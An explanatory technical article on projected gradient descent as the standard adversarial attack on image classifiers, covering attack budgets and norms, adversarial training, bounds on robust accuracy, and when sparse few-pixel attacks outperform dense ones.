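# Projected gradient descent as the standard adversarial attack: what its strength means and when sparse attacks beat it

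## Adversarial examples, attack budgets and how projected gradient descent works

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an algorithm for finding small changes to an input that make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Since 2017 it has been the usual way to test whether a model, most often an image classifier, can withstand deliberate attempts to fool it. PGD changes almost every number in the input by a little, whereas sparse attacks change a few numbers, or only one, by a lot. The practical questions are how much resisting PGD shows about a model's robustness, and when a sparse attack would have been a harder test.

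An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term. One of the networks they studied was AlexNet, which sorts photographs into object categories. They randomly picked photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly, then used an optimisation routine to look for the smallest change that would produce a label of their choosing. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph printed in the paper as an ostrich. The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is very hard to see.

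Adversarial examples are worst cases, and finding them takes a search because random noise is far less effective at fooling a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Changes computed for that classifier, roughly a sixteenth of the size, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

### What the attacker may do

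A claim that a model is robust means little unless it specifies the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe an attacker by its goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the model, from black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. PGD is a white-box attack because it needs the gradient of the model's loss. White-box attacks are the stricter test, since a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but a model that withstands the less informed attacker may still fail against the fully informed one.

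An attacker's capabilities are defined by a set of permitted changes, called the allowed set. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the paper that made PGD the standard attack, calls this set S. The budget is the number that fixes its size. The original input is x, the altered input is x′, and the change is δ = x′ − x, which has one entry per coordinate. A coordinate is a single input number. A colour pixel has three, so a 32 by 32 colour image has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 coordinates.

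Researchers commonly measure δ in four ways. The table shows each measure for two changes to a two-coordinate input, one spread over both coordinates and one concentrated on the first.

| Limit | Quantity it caps | Size of (0.10, −0.10) | Size of (0.20, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length of the change | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
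| ℓ0 | number of changed coordinates | 2 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.10 permits the spread-out change but not the concentrated one. An ℓ0 budget of 1 does the opposite, and an ℓ1 budget of 0.20 permits both. The choice of budget therefore partly determines whether the limit favors a dense attack, which changes most coordinates slightly, or a sparse attack, which changes only a few.

For images, the ℓ0 norm usually counts changed pixels. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) count a pixel as changed if any of its colour channels has changed, and they let the new value be anything in the valid range. They also point out that this allowed set is not convex. If two changes each alter a different single pixel, the point halfway between them alters both pixels and so exceeds a one-pixel budget. Under the other three limits, the halfway point between two permitted changes is always permitted, which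 makes it much easier to move gradually through the set.

Carlini and colleagues concede that none of these limits describes a real attacker very well. They defend the limits because, they say, a model that fails against such small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

### Keeping score

A classifier gives each class a score and answers with the highest. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a paper on attacks that change few pixels, writes it as

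$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x'),$$

where y is the correct class and f_j is the score of class j. If "cat" is correct and scores 4.1 while "dog" scores 3.6, the margin is 0.5. An untargeted attack succeeds when it pushes the margin below zero.

Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model classifies correctly both with and without a given attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack reaches its goal, and researchers usually count only inputs the model originally classified correctly. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 greyscale images of clothing. One classifier had 86.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.0% robust accuracy under PGD. Its error rate under attack was therefore 27%, but the attack's success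 rate was only about 15%, because that rate excludes the 14% of images the model had already misclassified.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

PGD grew out of a simpler attack by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. During training, a network's weights move so as to lower a loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. An attacker can leave the weights alone and move the input so as to raise the loss. Near x, the loss changes by approximately the sum of g_i δ_i over all coordinates, where g_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to coordinate i. If no coordinate may move by more than ε, each term is largest when its coordinate moves by the full ε in the direction of the sign of g_i. That gives the fast gradient sign method:

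$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

with θ for the network's weights. The size of g_i drops out. A coordinate that barely matters moves exactly as far as one that matters a great deal.

The effect can be large because the small contributions add up. In a linear model with n coordinates and an average absolute weight of w, this change shifts the output by εwn. If a thousand coordinates each move by 0.01, too little to notice, the output shifts by 10w. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, to change the label the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

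For logistic regression, a linear model, no change within the ℓ∞ limit does more damage than the one this method finds. One such model misclassified 1.6% of handwritten threes and sevens before the attack and 99% after it, with ε = 0.25. Neural networks are nonlinear, so the gradient at x may be a poor guide to how the loss behaves at a distance of ε. Carlini and Wagner noted in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the method was designed for speed, not to find the best attack.

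### Many steps: projected gradient descent

PGD fixes this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, a step size α and T steps, it runs as follows.

1. Start at a random point of the allowed set: add to each coordinate of x a number drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by α, upwards where its derivative is positive and downwards where it is negative.
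4. Project back onto the allowed set: if a coordinate now lies more than ε from its original value, put it back at exactly ε from that value.
5. Clip to the valid range: if a coordinate lies below 0 or above 1, set it to 0 or 1.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until T steps are done.
7. Restart from a new random point as often as the computing budget allows, and keep the best result for each input.

Lines 2 to 4 in one formula, with Π for the projection, are

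$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Projected gradient descent keeps the name of the general optimisation method, even though the attack increases the loss. Increasing the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

Suppose projected gradient descent attacks the two-coordinate input (0.50, 0.20) with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.10 and a step size of 0.04, and the gradient signs are always (+, −). The first coordinate can range from 0.40 to 0.60 and the second from 0.10 to 0.30. To simplify the arithmetic, this example skips the random start in line 1 and begins at the input itself. The first step reaches (0.54, 0.16) and the second (0.58, 0.12). Without projection, the third would reach (0.62, 0.08), which is 0.12 from the original in both coordinates and so exceeds the budget. Projection moves it back to (0.60, 0.10), a corner of the allowed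 square, and every further step ends at the same corner.

The fast gradient sign method would have reached that corner in one step, so the extra steps made no difference here. They help when the signs of the gradient change along the way. If the derivative with respect to the second coordinate turned positive at (0.58, 0.12), PGD's third step would lead to (0.60, 0.16), whereas the one-step method would still have gone to (0.60, 0.10). Clipping has no effect in this example, but it would if the second coordinate had started at 0.05, because the budget would let it fall to −0.05 and pixel values cannot be negative.

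Random starts and restarts help because a single run can end on a local peak of the loss or begin where the gradient is useless, and a run from another point may do better. The basic iterative method, an older attack, is PGD without the random start. Carlini and colleagues consider the two so similar that running both adds little to a test.

The settings are a matter of convention. Durgule used 20 steps of 0.25ε with three restarts, and counted an image as broken if any run broke it. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) sets the step size to α = 2.5ε/T, where T is the number of steps. The steps then add up to 2.5ε, more than the 2ε between opposite sides of the allowed set, so a run can reach any corner from any starting point.

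PGD is highly effective against an ordinary network. Durgule's classifier with standard training correctly classified 91.6% of the 10,000 test images when they were unaltered, but none of them under PGD with ε = 0.1.

### The same algorithm in training and in testing

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. They asked for weights that make it small even after an attacker has done the worst that S permits:

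$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The trainer chooses weights to minimize the largest loss the attacker can cause. Nobody can compute that largest loss, the inner maximum, exactly for a large network, so adversarial training approximates it with PGD. The trainer runs PGD on each batch of inputs, keeps the correct labels, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs. Danskin's theorem supports this procedure by showing that, under certain smoothness conditions, the gradient at the worst-case input is the right one for the outer minimization. Common networks break those conditions, and PGD finds the worst case only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the worst-case loss fall steadily during training.

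Training a network against a weak attack may not protect it from a stronger one. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a network on the output of their one-step attack, which cut its error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger attack budgets, networks trained this way learn to handle the narrow range of examples the one-step attack produces but have no resistance to PGD.

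PGD is also used to test networks after training. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using 7 PGD steps and a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. The same network's accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. Mądry and colleagues also drew a much broader claim from this work, that PGD is in effect the strongest attack that uses only gradients.

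If the same algorithm is used for training and testing, the network may be fitted to that particular attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the training attack is likely to overstate robustness, however strong people believe that attack to be. Many evaluators now run a fixed set of different attacks instead, such as AutoAttack.

### What a failed attack leaves open

The network misclassified 12.7% of the test images before any attack. For another 41.5%, PGD found altered images inside the allowed set that the network misclassifies, and anyone can confirm these failures by running the network once on each. PGD found no such image for the remaining 45.8%, either because none exists or because PGD missed it. The 45.8% is therefore an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy.

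In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss that attack achieves. This gap can be very large. One defence they re-examined had 75% accuracy in its original evaluation but less than 10% under a stronger attack. A frequent cause is gradient masking, where harmful input changes exist but the model's gradients do not lead an attacker to them.

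A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof that no change in the allowed set can alter the label. Gowal and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), trained networks to make such proofs feasible. For one digit classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, PGD found errors on 6.12% of test images, and the proof method ruled out errors on all but 8.05%. True robust accuracy therefore lies between 91.95% and 93.88%, an unusually narrow range. PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts failed on one image of an "eight", although an exact solver found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a "two".

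PGD misses adversarial examples for other images too. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), Tjeng and colleagues used an exact solver on several small classifiers. It found an adversarial example for every test image that PGD had broken and for some that PGD had not, which raised the proven error rate above PGD's for every classifier and budget they compared.

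Researchers can even build such misses on purpose. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains 26 networks trained to hide 206 planted adversarial examples from ordinary attacks. It is meant to catch faulty verifiers, which are programs meant to prove robustness, and a version of it was among the benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Because these networks are artificial, they are weak evidence of how often PGD fails on ordinary ones, but they show that it is not guaranteed to succeed. A proof could establish whether a network is robust, but according to NIST, proofs still take a lot of computation and scale poorly to large networks. In most cases, the only result available is the upper bound from an attack.

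The bound also applies only to one set of allowed changes. Durgule's classifier with 73.0% robust accuracy was trained against a budget of 0.1, and its robust accuracy was 8.35% at a budget of 0.2. The type of limit matters just as much. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the limit the defence was designed for. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of ℓ∞ size 1, so a sparse attack that does this doesn't refute a claim about ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, though it may well show that the claim is of limited use.

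## What geometry predicts about dense and sparse attacks

Whether a dense or a sparse attack does more damage depends on the shape of the allowed set and on how evenly the model's sensitivity is spread over the input. Both effects are easiest to see when the margin is linear, because the best attack under each limit then has an exact formula. For a margin that is linear near x,

$$m(x+\delta) - m(x) = \sum_i g_i \delta_i,$$

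where g_i is the derivative of the margin with respect to coordinate i. The attacker wants this sum to be as far below zero as the budget permits.

### The best attack under each limit

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best attack is the fast gradient sign method, which moves every coordinate by the full ε, here against the sign of the margin's derivative in that coordinate. This lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the |g_i|.

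Under an ℓ2 limit, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps the fall at ε times the Euclidean length of g. The attacker reaches this cap by moving directly against the gradient, which changes each coordinate in proportion to its derivative.

An ℓ1 limit makes the coordinates share a single allowance. Each unit of it buys a fall of |g_i| when spent on coordinate i, so the attacker should spend everything where |g_i| is largest:

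$$\Big|\sum_i g_i\delta_i\Big| \le \max_i |g_i| \sum_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \max_i |g_i|.$$

The best change is then to a single coordinate. If several coordinates tie for the largest derivative, any split between them does equally well.

An ℓ0 limit caps how many coordinates the attacker can change, but each of those can move anywhere within the valid range. Suppose coordinate i can move by r_i in the useful direction before it hits 0 or 1. Its gain is |g_i| r_i, and the attacker changes the k coordinates with the largest gains. When the limit counts pixels, the attacker adds up the gains of each pixel's three colour channels and changes the k pixels with the largest totals.

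The table applies all four rules to an input (0.1, 0.8, 0.5) with derivatives (3, 1, −1).

| Limit | Best change | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, budget 0.1 | (−0.10, −0.10, +0.10) | 0.50 |
| ℓ2, budget 0.1 | (−0.09, −0.03, +0.03) | 0.33 |
| ℓ1, budget 0.1 | (−0.10, 0, 0) | 0.30 |
| ℓ0, one coordinate | (0, −0.80, 0) | 0.80 |

The ℓ0 attack skips the most sensitive coordinate, which is already at 0.1 and has almost no room to fall.

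PGD steps in these same directions. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, describe it as a steepest-descent method, meaning that each step moves in the direction that changes the loss fastest for a step of a given size. That direction depends on the norm used to measure size. It is the sign of the gradient for ℓ∞, the gradient divided by its length for ℓ2, and the single coordinate with the largest derivative for ℓ1. So PGD isn't inherently dense, although the ℓ1 version is slow because it changes only one coordinate per step.

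In practice, the best ℓ1 attack usually changes more than one coordinate. Tramèr and Boneh used an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255, about 7.8, on CIFAR-10. No coordinate can move by more than 1, so an attacker must change at least eight coordinates to use the full budget. Real margins also curve, so spreading the change over more coordinates can help. Zhong and Liu point to ℓ1 attacks that fool models with changes that are not sparse at all.

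### When a sparse attack can win

If two attacks have the same allowed set, then by definition neither can do more damage than the best change in that set, whether or not the model is linear. So when a sparse attack beats PGD, either PGD searched badly or the two attacks had different allowed sets. A bad search means the model's robust accuracy under PGD's limit was overstated, while a different allowed set doesn't change that figure but reveals a weakness to another kind of change.

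For a linear margin under an ℓ∞ limit, the dense attack should win easily. A sparse attack that changes k coordinates by at most ε reduces the margin by at most ε times the sum of the k largest |g_i|. If all 3,072 derivatives are equal, changing one coordinate does only 1/3,072 as much damage as the dense attack. A sparse attack that beats PGD within the same small ℓ∞ limit is therefore strong evidence that PGD's search failed.

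On a linear model, an attacker gains nothing by blending ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes. If the attacker uses half of each budget, or any other split, the damage is a weighted average of what the two full budgets would achieve, so it can't exceed the larger one. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for linear classifiers and for models that are linear throughout both allowed sets. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had 61.1% accuracy when the attacker chose the better of the two attacks for each image, and 58.0% when the attacker could blend them. This small difference is roughly what we would expect from a nearly linear model.

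The same geometry can make it impossible to resist both attacks at once. Tramèr and Boneh analyse an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1, in which one strong coordinate usually equals the class label and many weak coordinates each lean very slightly towards it. If there are 10,000 weak coordinates, each with a mean of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, a classifier that adds them up is right 97.7% of the time. An ℓ∞ change of 0.04 reverses every mean and cuts the classifier's accuracy to 2.3%, while an ℓ1 change of 2 shifts the sum, which averages 200 times the label, by only 2. If a classifier reads only the strong coordinate, an ℓ1 change of 2 can flip that coordinate, but the ℓ∞ change is too small to. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can get its average error rate over the two attacks below 50% on this task. Real data need not look like this, but the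 example shows why training against dense changes might leave a model open to sparse ones.

### How many pixels equal a dense change

Dense and sparse attacks are allowed different kinds of change, so to compare them we can calculate how many fully changed pixels lower the margin as much as a small change to every pixel. If all 3,072 derivatives of the margin for a 32 by 32 colour image have the same size g, a dense change of 8/255 lowers the margin by 3,072 × 8/255 × g, or about 96g. Changing one pixel by the full range in all three channels lowers it by 3g, so a sparse attack must change about 32 pixels to match the dense attack.

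Few pixels have the full range available, because a channel at 0.5 can move by only 0.5 either way. If half the range is available on average, each pixel contributes 1.5g and the count doubles to about 64. The fraction of pixels needed is the ℓ∞ budget ε divided by the average available change, regardless of image size. At the budget of 0.3 common for handwritten digits, even full-range changes would have to cover 30% of the image.

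A sparse attack needs fewer pixels to match a dense one when the derivatives are unequal. Suppose 51 of the 1,024 pixels are ten times as sensitive as the other 973. In units of one ordinary pixel, the total sensitivity is 510 + 973 = 1,483, and the dense change achieves 8/255 of that, about 46.5. Each sensitive pixel contributes 10 if it can change by the full range, so five of them are enough, or ten with half the range. A single full-range pixel could match the dense attack only if it had 8/255 of the total sensitivity, about 32 times the average pixel's.

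With equal derivatives, the dense change and the 32-pixel change that does the same damage both have an ℓ1 size of about 96. Their Euclidean (ℓ2) lengths are 1.7 and 9.8, so an ℓ2 limit heavily favours the dense change. All these counts assume that the derivative still holds when a pixel goes from black to white, which is much less certain than for a change of 8/255.

### Effective dimension and the damage from one coordinate

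Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, proposed a single number for how unequal the sensitivities are. Their models predict the flow in a heat exchanger from 102 inputs, so the output is a list of thousands of numbers instead of a class. The Jacobian of such a model is its table of derivatives, with one column per input coordinate. The length of column i, written s_i, measures how far the whole output moves per unit of change in that coordinate. The effective dimension is

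$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i s_i\big)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

It equals 1 if a single coordinate has all the sensitivity, and it equals the number of coordinates if they are all equally sensitive.

Now compare an attack that moves one coordinate by ε with a dense attack that moves all of them by ε. Assume that the Jacobian's columns are orthogonal, meaning that each coordinate pushes the output at right angles to every other. By Pythagoras, the dense attack moves the output by ε√(Σs_i²). The best single coordinate moves it by ε s_max, where s_max is the largest sensitivity. Roy and colleagues prove that the ratio of the two is at least 1/√d_eff:

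$$\frac{s_{\max}}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}} \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}}.$$

This bound holds because no s_i exceeds s_max, so Σs_i² ≤ s_max Σs_i. Dividing both sides by √(Σs_i²) · Σs_i turns the left side into 1/√d_eff and the right side into the ratio. The two sides are equal when all the nonzero sensitivities are equal.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose one coordinate has a sensitivity of 10 and each of the other 101 has a sensitivity of 1. The sensitivities sum to 111 and their squares to 201, so the effective dimension is 111²/201 = 61.3 and the bound is 0.13. The true ratio is 10/√201 = 0.71. A model whose 61 coordinates are equally sensitive has almost the same effective dimension, but there changing one coordinate does only 13% of the dense damage. Roy and colleagues interpret effective dimension as the number of coordinates an attacker must change to do substantial damage.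 Under that interpretation, an attacker would need to change about 61 coordinates in the first model, but changing just the most sensitive one does 71% of the dense damage.

This bound fails for a classifier's margin. The margin is a single number, so each column of its Jacobian is also a single number, and two nonzero numbers can't be at right angles. The attacker picks the sign of each change so that every effect lowers the margin, and the effects add directly. The dense attack does 10 + 101 = 111 units of damage and the best coordinate does 10, or 9%, which is below the bound's minimum of 13%. Dividing the same inequality by (Σs_i)² gives a weaker bound that does hold for the margin. The best coordinate always does at least 1/d_eff of the dense damage, which is 1.6% here.

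The result depends on the orthogonality assumption, which determines the combined effect of the 101 weak coordinates. If their effects on the output are at right angles, they combine to √101, or about 10, which is no more than the effect of the strong coordinate alone. If they all push the output in the same direction, they combine to 101.

Orthogonal columns are the most favourable case for a single-coordinate attack. Averaging the squared output change over every combination of upward and downward moves cancels the cross terms and leaves ε²Σs_i². At least one combination must reach that average, so the best dense attack moves the output by at least ε√(Σs_i²). The triangle inequality limits the change to at most εΣs_i. In this example, one coordinate therefore achieves between 9% and 71% of the output change from the best dense attack, whatever the angles between the columns.

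To justify the assumption, Roy and colleagues report that the average cosine between pairs of columns was below 0.05, where 0 means a right angle. With 102 columns, even small overlaps can add up. If every pair in the example had a cosine of 0.05, the best dense attack would achieve at least 28.4 units instead of 14.2, and the single coordinate's share would fall from 71% to 35% or less. The bound is a reasonable rough guide for models with many outputs, but it doesn't apply to the margin of an image classifier.

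### Whether PGD finds the maximum

On a linear margin, one signed gradient step of size ε finds the best ℓ∞ attack. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that for a network with no nonlinear units, the standard verification questions become linear programs, which computers solve efficiently. Most networks do have nonlinear units, and a common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a ReLU network is still exactly linear, apart from a constant, within any region where the same units stay active. Verifying the whole network is difficult because there can be so many of these regions.

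*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) puts that number at up to the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) for ℓ layers, n units per hidden layer and d input coordinates. One hidden layer of 100 units with only ten inputs allows about 2 × 10¹³ regions. The paper proves that, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no method does essentially better in the worst case than checking the regions one by one. Even approximating the network's maximum within any fixed factor is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every network would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for approximation within a fixed additive error, in networks only a few units wide that run repeatedly on their own output.

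*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a concrete example of the difficulty. It constructs a network that has one input per point of a graph and adds up |x_i − x_j| over all linked pairs, using two ReLUs for each link. The network's largest output on inputs between 0 and 1 equals the largest number of links that any division of the points into two groups can cut. Finding that number is a classic hard problem.

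PGD can get stuck below the maximum even with only four inputs arranged in a ring. Suppose a network computes |a−b| + |b−c| + |c−d| + |d−a|, which has a maximum of 4 at (0, 1, 0, 1). PGD starts at (0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.8) to maximize the output, and each coordinate can take any value from 0 to 1. Coordinate a is below both its neighbours, so it falls to 0, while c is above both of its neighbours, so it rises to 1. Coordinates b and d each lie between their neighbours, so their slopes cancel and they never move. The run ends with an output of 2.

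A start at (0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9) does reach 4. One random start in three succeeds, so a few restarts solve the ring. But in a network of fifty separate rings, all fifty must start well in the same run, which happens about once in 7 × 10²³ runs.

Such networks are contrived, but the hardness doesn't depend on perfectly chosen weights. Soltanalian shows that, for a related construction, the worst case remains hard under a standard assumption even after adding small random noise to every weight. Soltanalian stresses that this doesn't make typical trained networks hard.

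*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with random weights that classify by the sign of their output. For an input with d coordinates and length √d, the output and the gradient's length both stay roughly constant as d grows, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d. A single gradient step of roughly constant length therefore flips the sign with high probability. Up to a constant factor, that step is 1/√d of the input's length, or 1.8% for 3,072 coordinates.

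*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) had already proved that gradient descent with small steps finds changes of this size in random networks whose layers get narrower. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) showed that such changes also exist in many other random networks of constant depth, again because these networks are very close to linear. These theorems help explain why gradient attacks so often succeed, but they don't cover trained networks or show that the attack finds the worst change. Bubeck and colleagues say that theory has yet to explain why some adversarially trained networks resist one gradient step but not several.

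Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, analysed PGD itself under an ℓ2 limit. For a random network with one hidden layer of smooth units, they proved that PGD with a small enough step η gets within a distance of order √η of a local maximum, in a number of steps of order 1/η². The proof requires a small ℓ2 limit and a hidden layer whose width is at least of order d^(5/2), which is about 520 million for a 32 by 32 colour image. The theorem also assumes plain gradient steps, whereas ℓ∞ PGD uses only the signs of the gradient's components.

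Signed steps have a weaker guarantee. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) show that taking the sign amounts to dividing each coordinate's step by the size of its current derivative. This rule can fail to converge even on convex problems. Suppose the loss peaks when a coordinate has moved by 0.03 and the step size is 0.02. Starting from zero, the attack moves to 0.02, then 0.04, and then alternates between the two. An ordinary gradient step would shrink as the slope flattened. This does no harm when the best point is a corner of the allowed set, as it is for a linear margin, because projection keeps the attack there.

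Small gradients can also stop PGD early. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) bounds how much an ℓ2 PGD run can raise a smooth loss. The smaller the total size of the gradients along the run's path, the lower the bound. The bound applies only to that run, so a much higher loss may exist elsewhere in the allowed set. No theorem establishes how far below the true maximum PGD typically stops on a trained network, which is why Mądry and colleagues based their case for PGD on measurements of the loss.

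## Loss measurements behind the claim that PGD is a universal first-order attack

Mądry and colleagues could not compute the true maximum of the loss, so they measured how much PGD's result depends on its starting point. They took five images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits. For each image, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ allowed set until the loss stopped rising. They did this on a network with standard training and on one with adversarial training. For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

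The PGD runs ended at many separate local maxima with similar loss. These maxima were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and their perturbations were nearly perpendicular to one another. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

Mądry and colleagues called PGD "universal" because they conjectured that no first-order attack would find significantly higher loss peaks. A first-order attack uses the model's outputs and the gradient of its loss, but no higher derivatives. They conceded that isolated, much higher peaks might exist, but argued that gradient methods would struggle to find them, since PGD had found none in many restarts. They compared considering only first-order attackers to the usual practice in cryptography of considering only attackers with limited computing time. The restriction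 seemed natural to them because practitioners train almost all neural networks with gradient methods.

They also attacked two adversarially trained networks, with these results for robust accuracy:

| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8 on the 0-to-255 scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
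| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |
| PGD on a different loss (40 steps on MNIST, 30 on CIFAR-10) | 94.0% | 46.8% |

These results were only a weak test of the conjecture, because no competing attack both had full knowledge of the network and searched very differently from PGD. The competing attacks were the one-step method, versions of PGD with a different loss or a chosen target label, and altered images computed for other networks.

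The MNIST column also shows that runs with similar losses can have different outcomes. With 40 steps, going from one run to 20 lowered robust accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, so a single run found only about two thirds of the failures that 20 runs found. When only two classes are plausible, the label flips once the loss passes ln 2, about 0.69. Runs on one image that end with losses between 0.65 and 0.72 therefore agree closely, but only those above 0.69 fool the network.

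### What agreement among runs can establish

Agreement among runs shows that PGD is consistent, but every run could still miss a higher loss peak. If one starting point in 33,000 leads to a given peak, 100,000 runs have about a 95% chance of finding it, but that chance falls to about 1% if only one in ten million does.

In the earlier contrived example of a network of fifty separate rings, PGD drives each ring to its maximum of 4 in a third of runs and leaves it at 2 in the rest. The total output of a run averages 133, with a standard deviation of about 7. More than nine runs in ten end between 120 and 146, and the best of 100,000 would typically reach about 164, although the true maximum is 200. The totals cluster because high and low results average out over fifty rings. Real networks are not sums of independent parts, but their losses do depend on many coordinates at once, so we might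 see a narrow spread whether or not PGD gets near the maximum.

PGD can miss the best attack even when every class score is linear, because the margin depends on whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and that class can change. Suppose an attacker may move one coordinate by up to 1 in either direction. Moving it up by 1 takes one wrong class from 0.6 behind the correct class to 0.1 behind, while moving it down by 1 takes another from 0.6 behind to 0.2 ahead. If PGD uses the margin as its loss and starts above the original value, it moves up and fails, and every such run ends with exactly the same loss. Half of the starting points are above the original value, so two restarts succeed only 75% of the time.

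Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, use an example of this kind to motivate an attack called MultiTargeted, which runs PGD against one wrong class at a time, raising that class's score relative to the correct one. They prove that on a linear model with a convex allowed set, one run per wrong class always finds the best attack. In a million trials with random three-class linear models, ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs for which a successful attack existed. When only one wrong class was within reach, it succeeded on 92.39%. More robust models tend to have fewer wrong classes within reach, so this weakness matters most when testing them.

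Trained networks can mislead PGD in a similar way. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* plotted the loss around the handwritten "eight" that PGD had failed to break. In the plots, a large part of the allowed set led PGD to one side, while the change that made the network answer "two" lay in another direction. Running PGD from more starting points in that large region would have led to the same wrong conclusion that the network was robust on this image.

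On small networks, exact solvers can measure how many errors PGD misses. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, PGD produced an error rate of 9.03% on an MNIST network trained on PGD examples, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, while the exact worst-case rate was 9.74%. The gap was larger on a network trained to minimize a provable bound on the loss, with a budget of 0.4, where PGD produced 39.22% and the exact rate was 48.98%. That network already misclassified 26.13% of unaltered images, so PGD found only 57% of the additional errors an attacker could cause.

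The same paper examined which images PGD misses, using a single random start per image. PGD nearly always succeeded when a change much smaller than the budget could fool the network. Its success rate fell sharply when the smallest such change was close to the budget, probably because few starting points then lead to the small region where the network fails.

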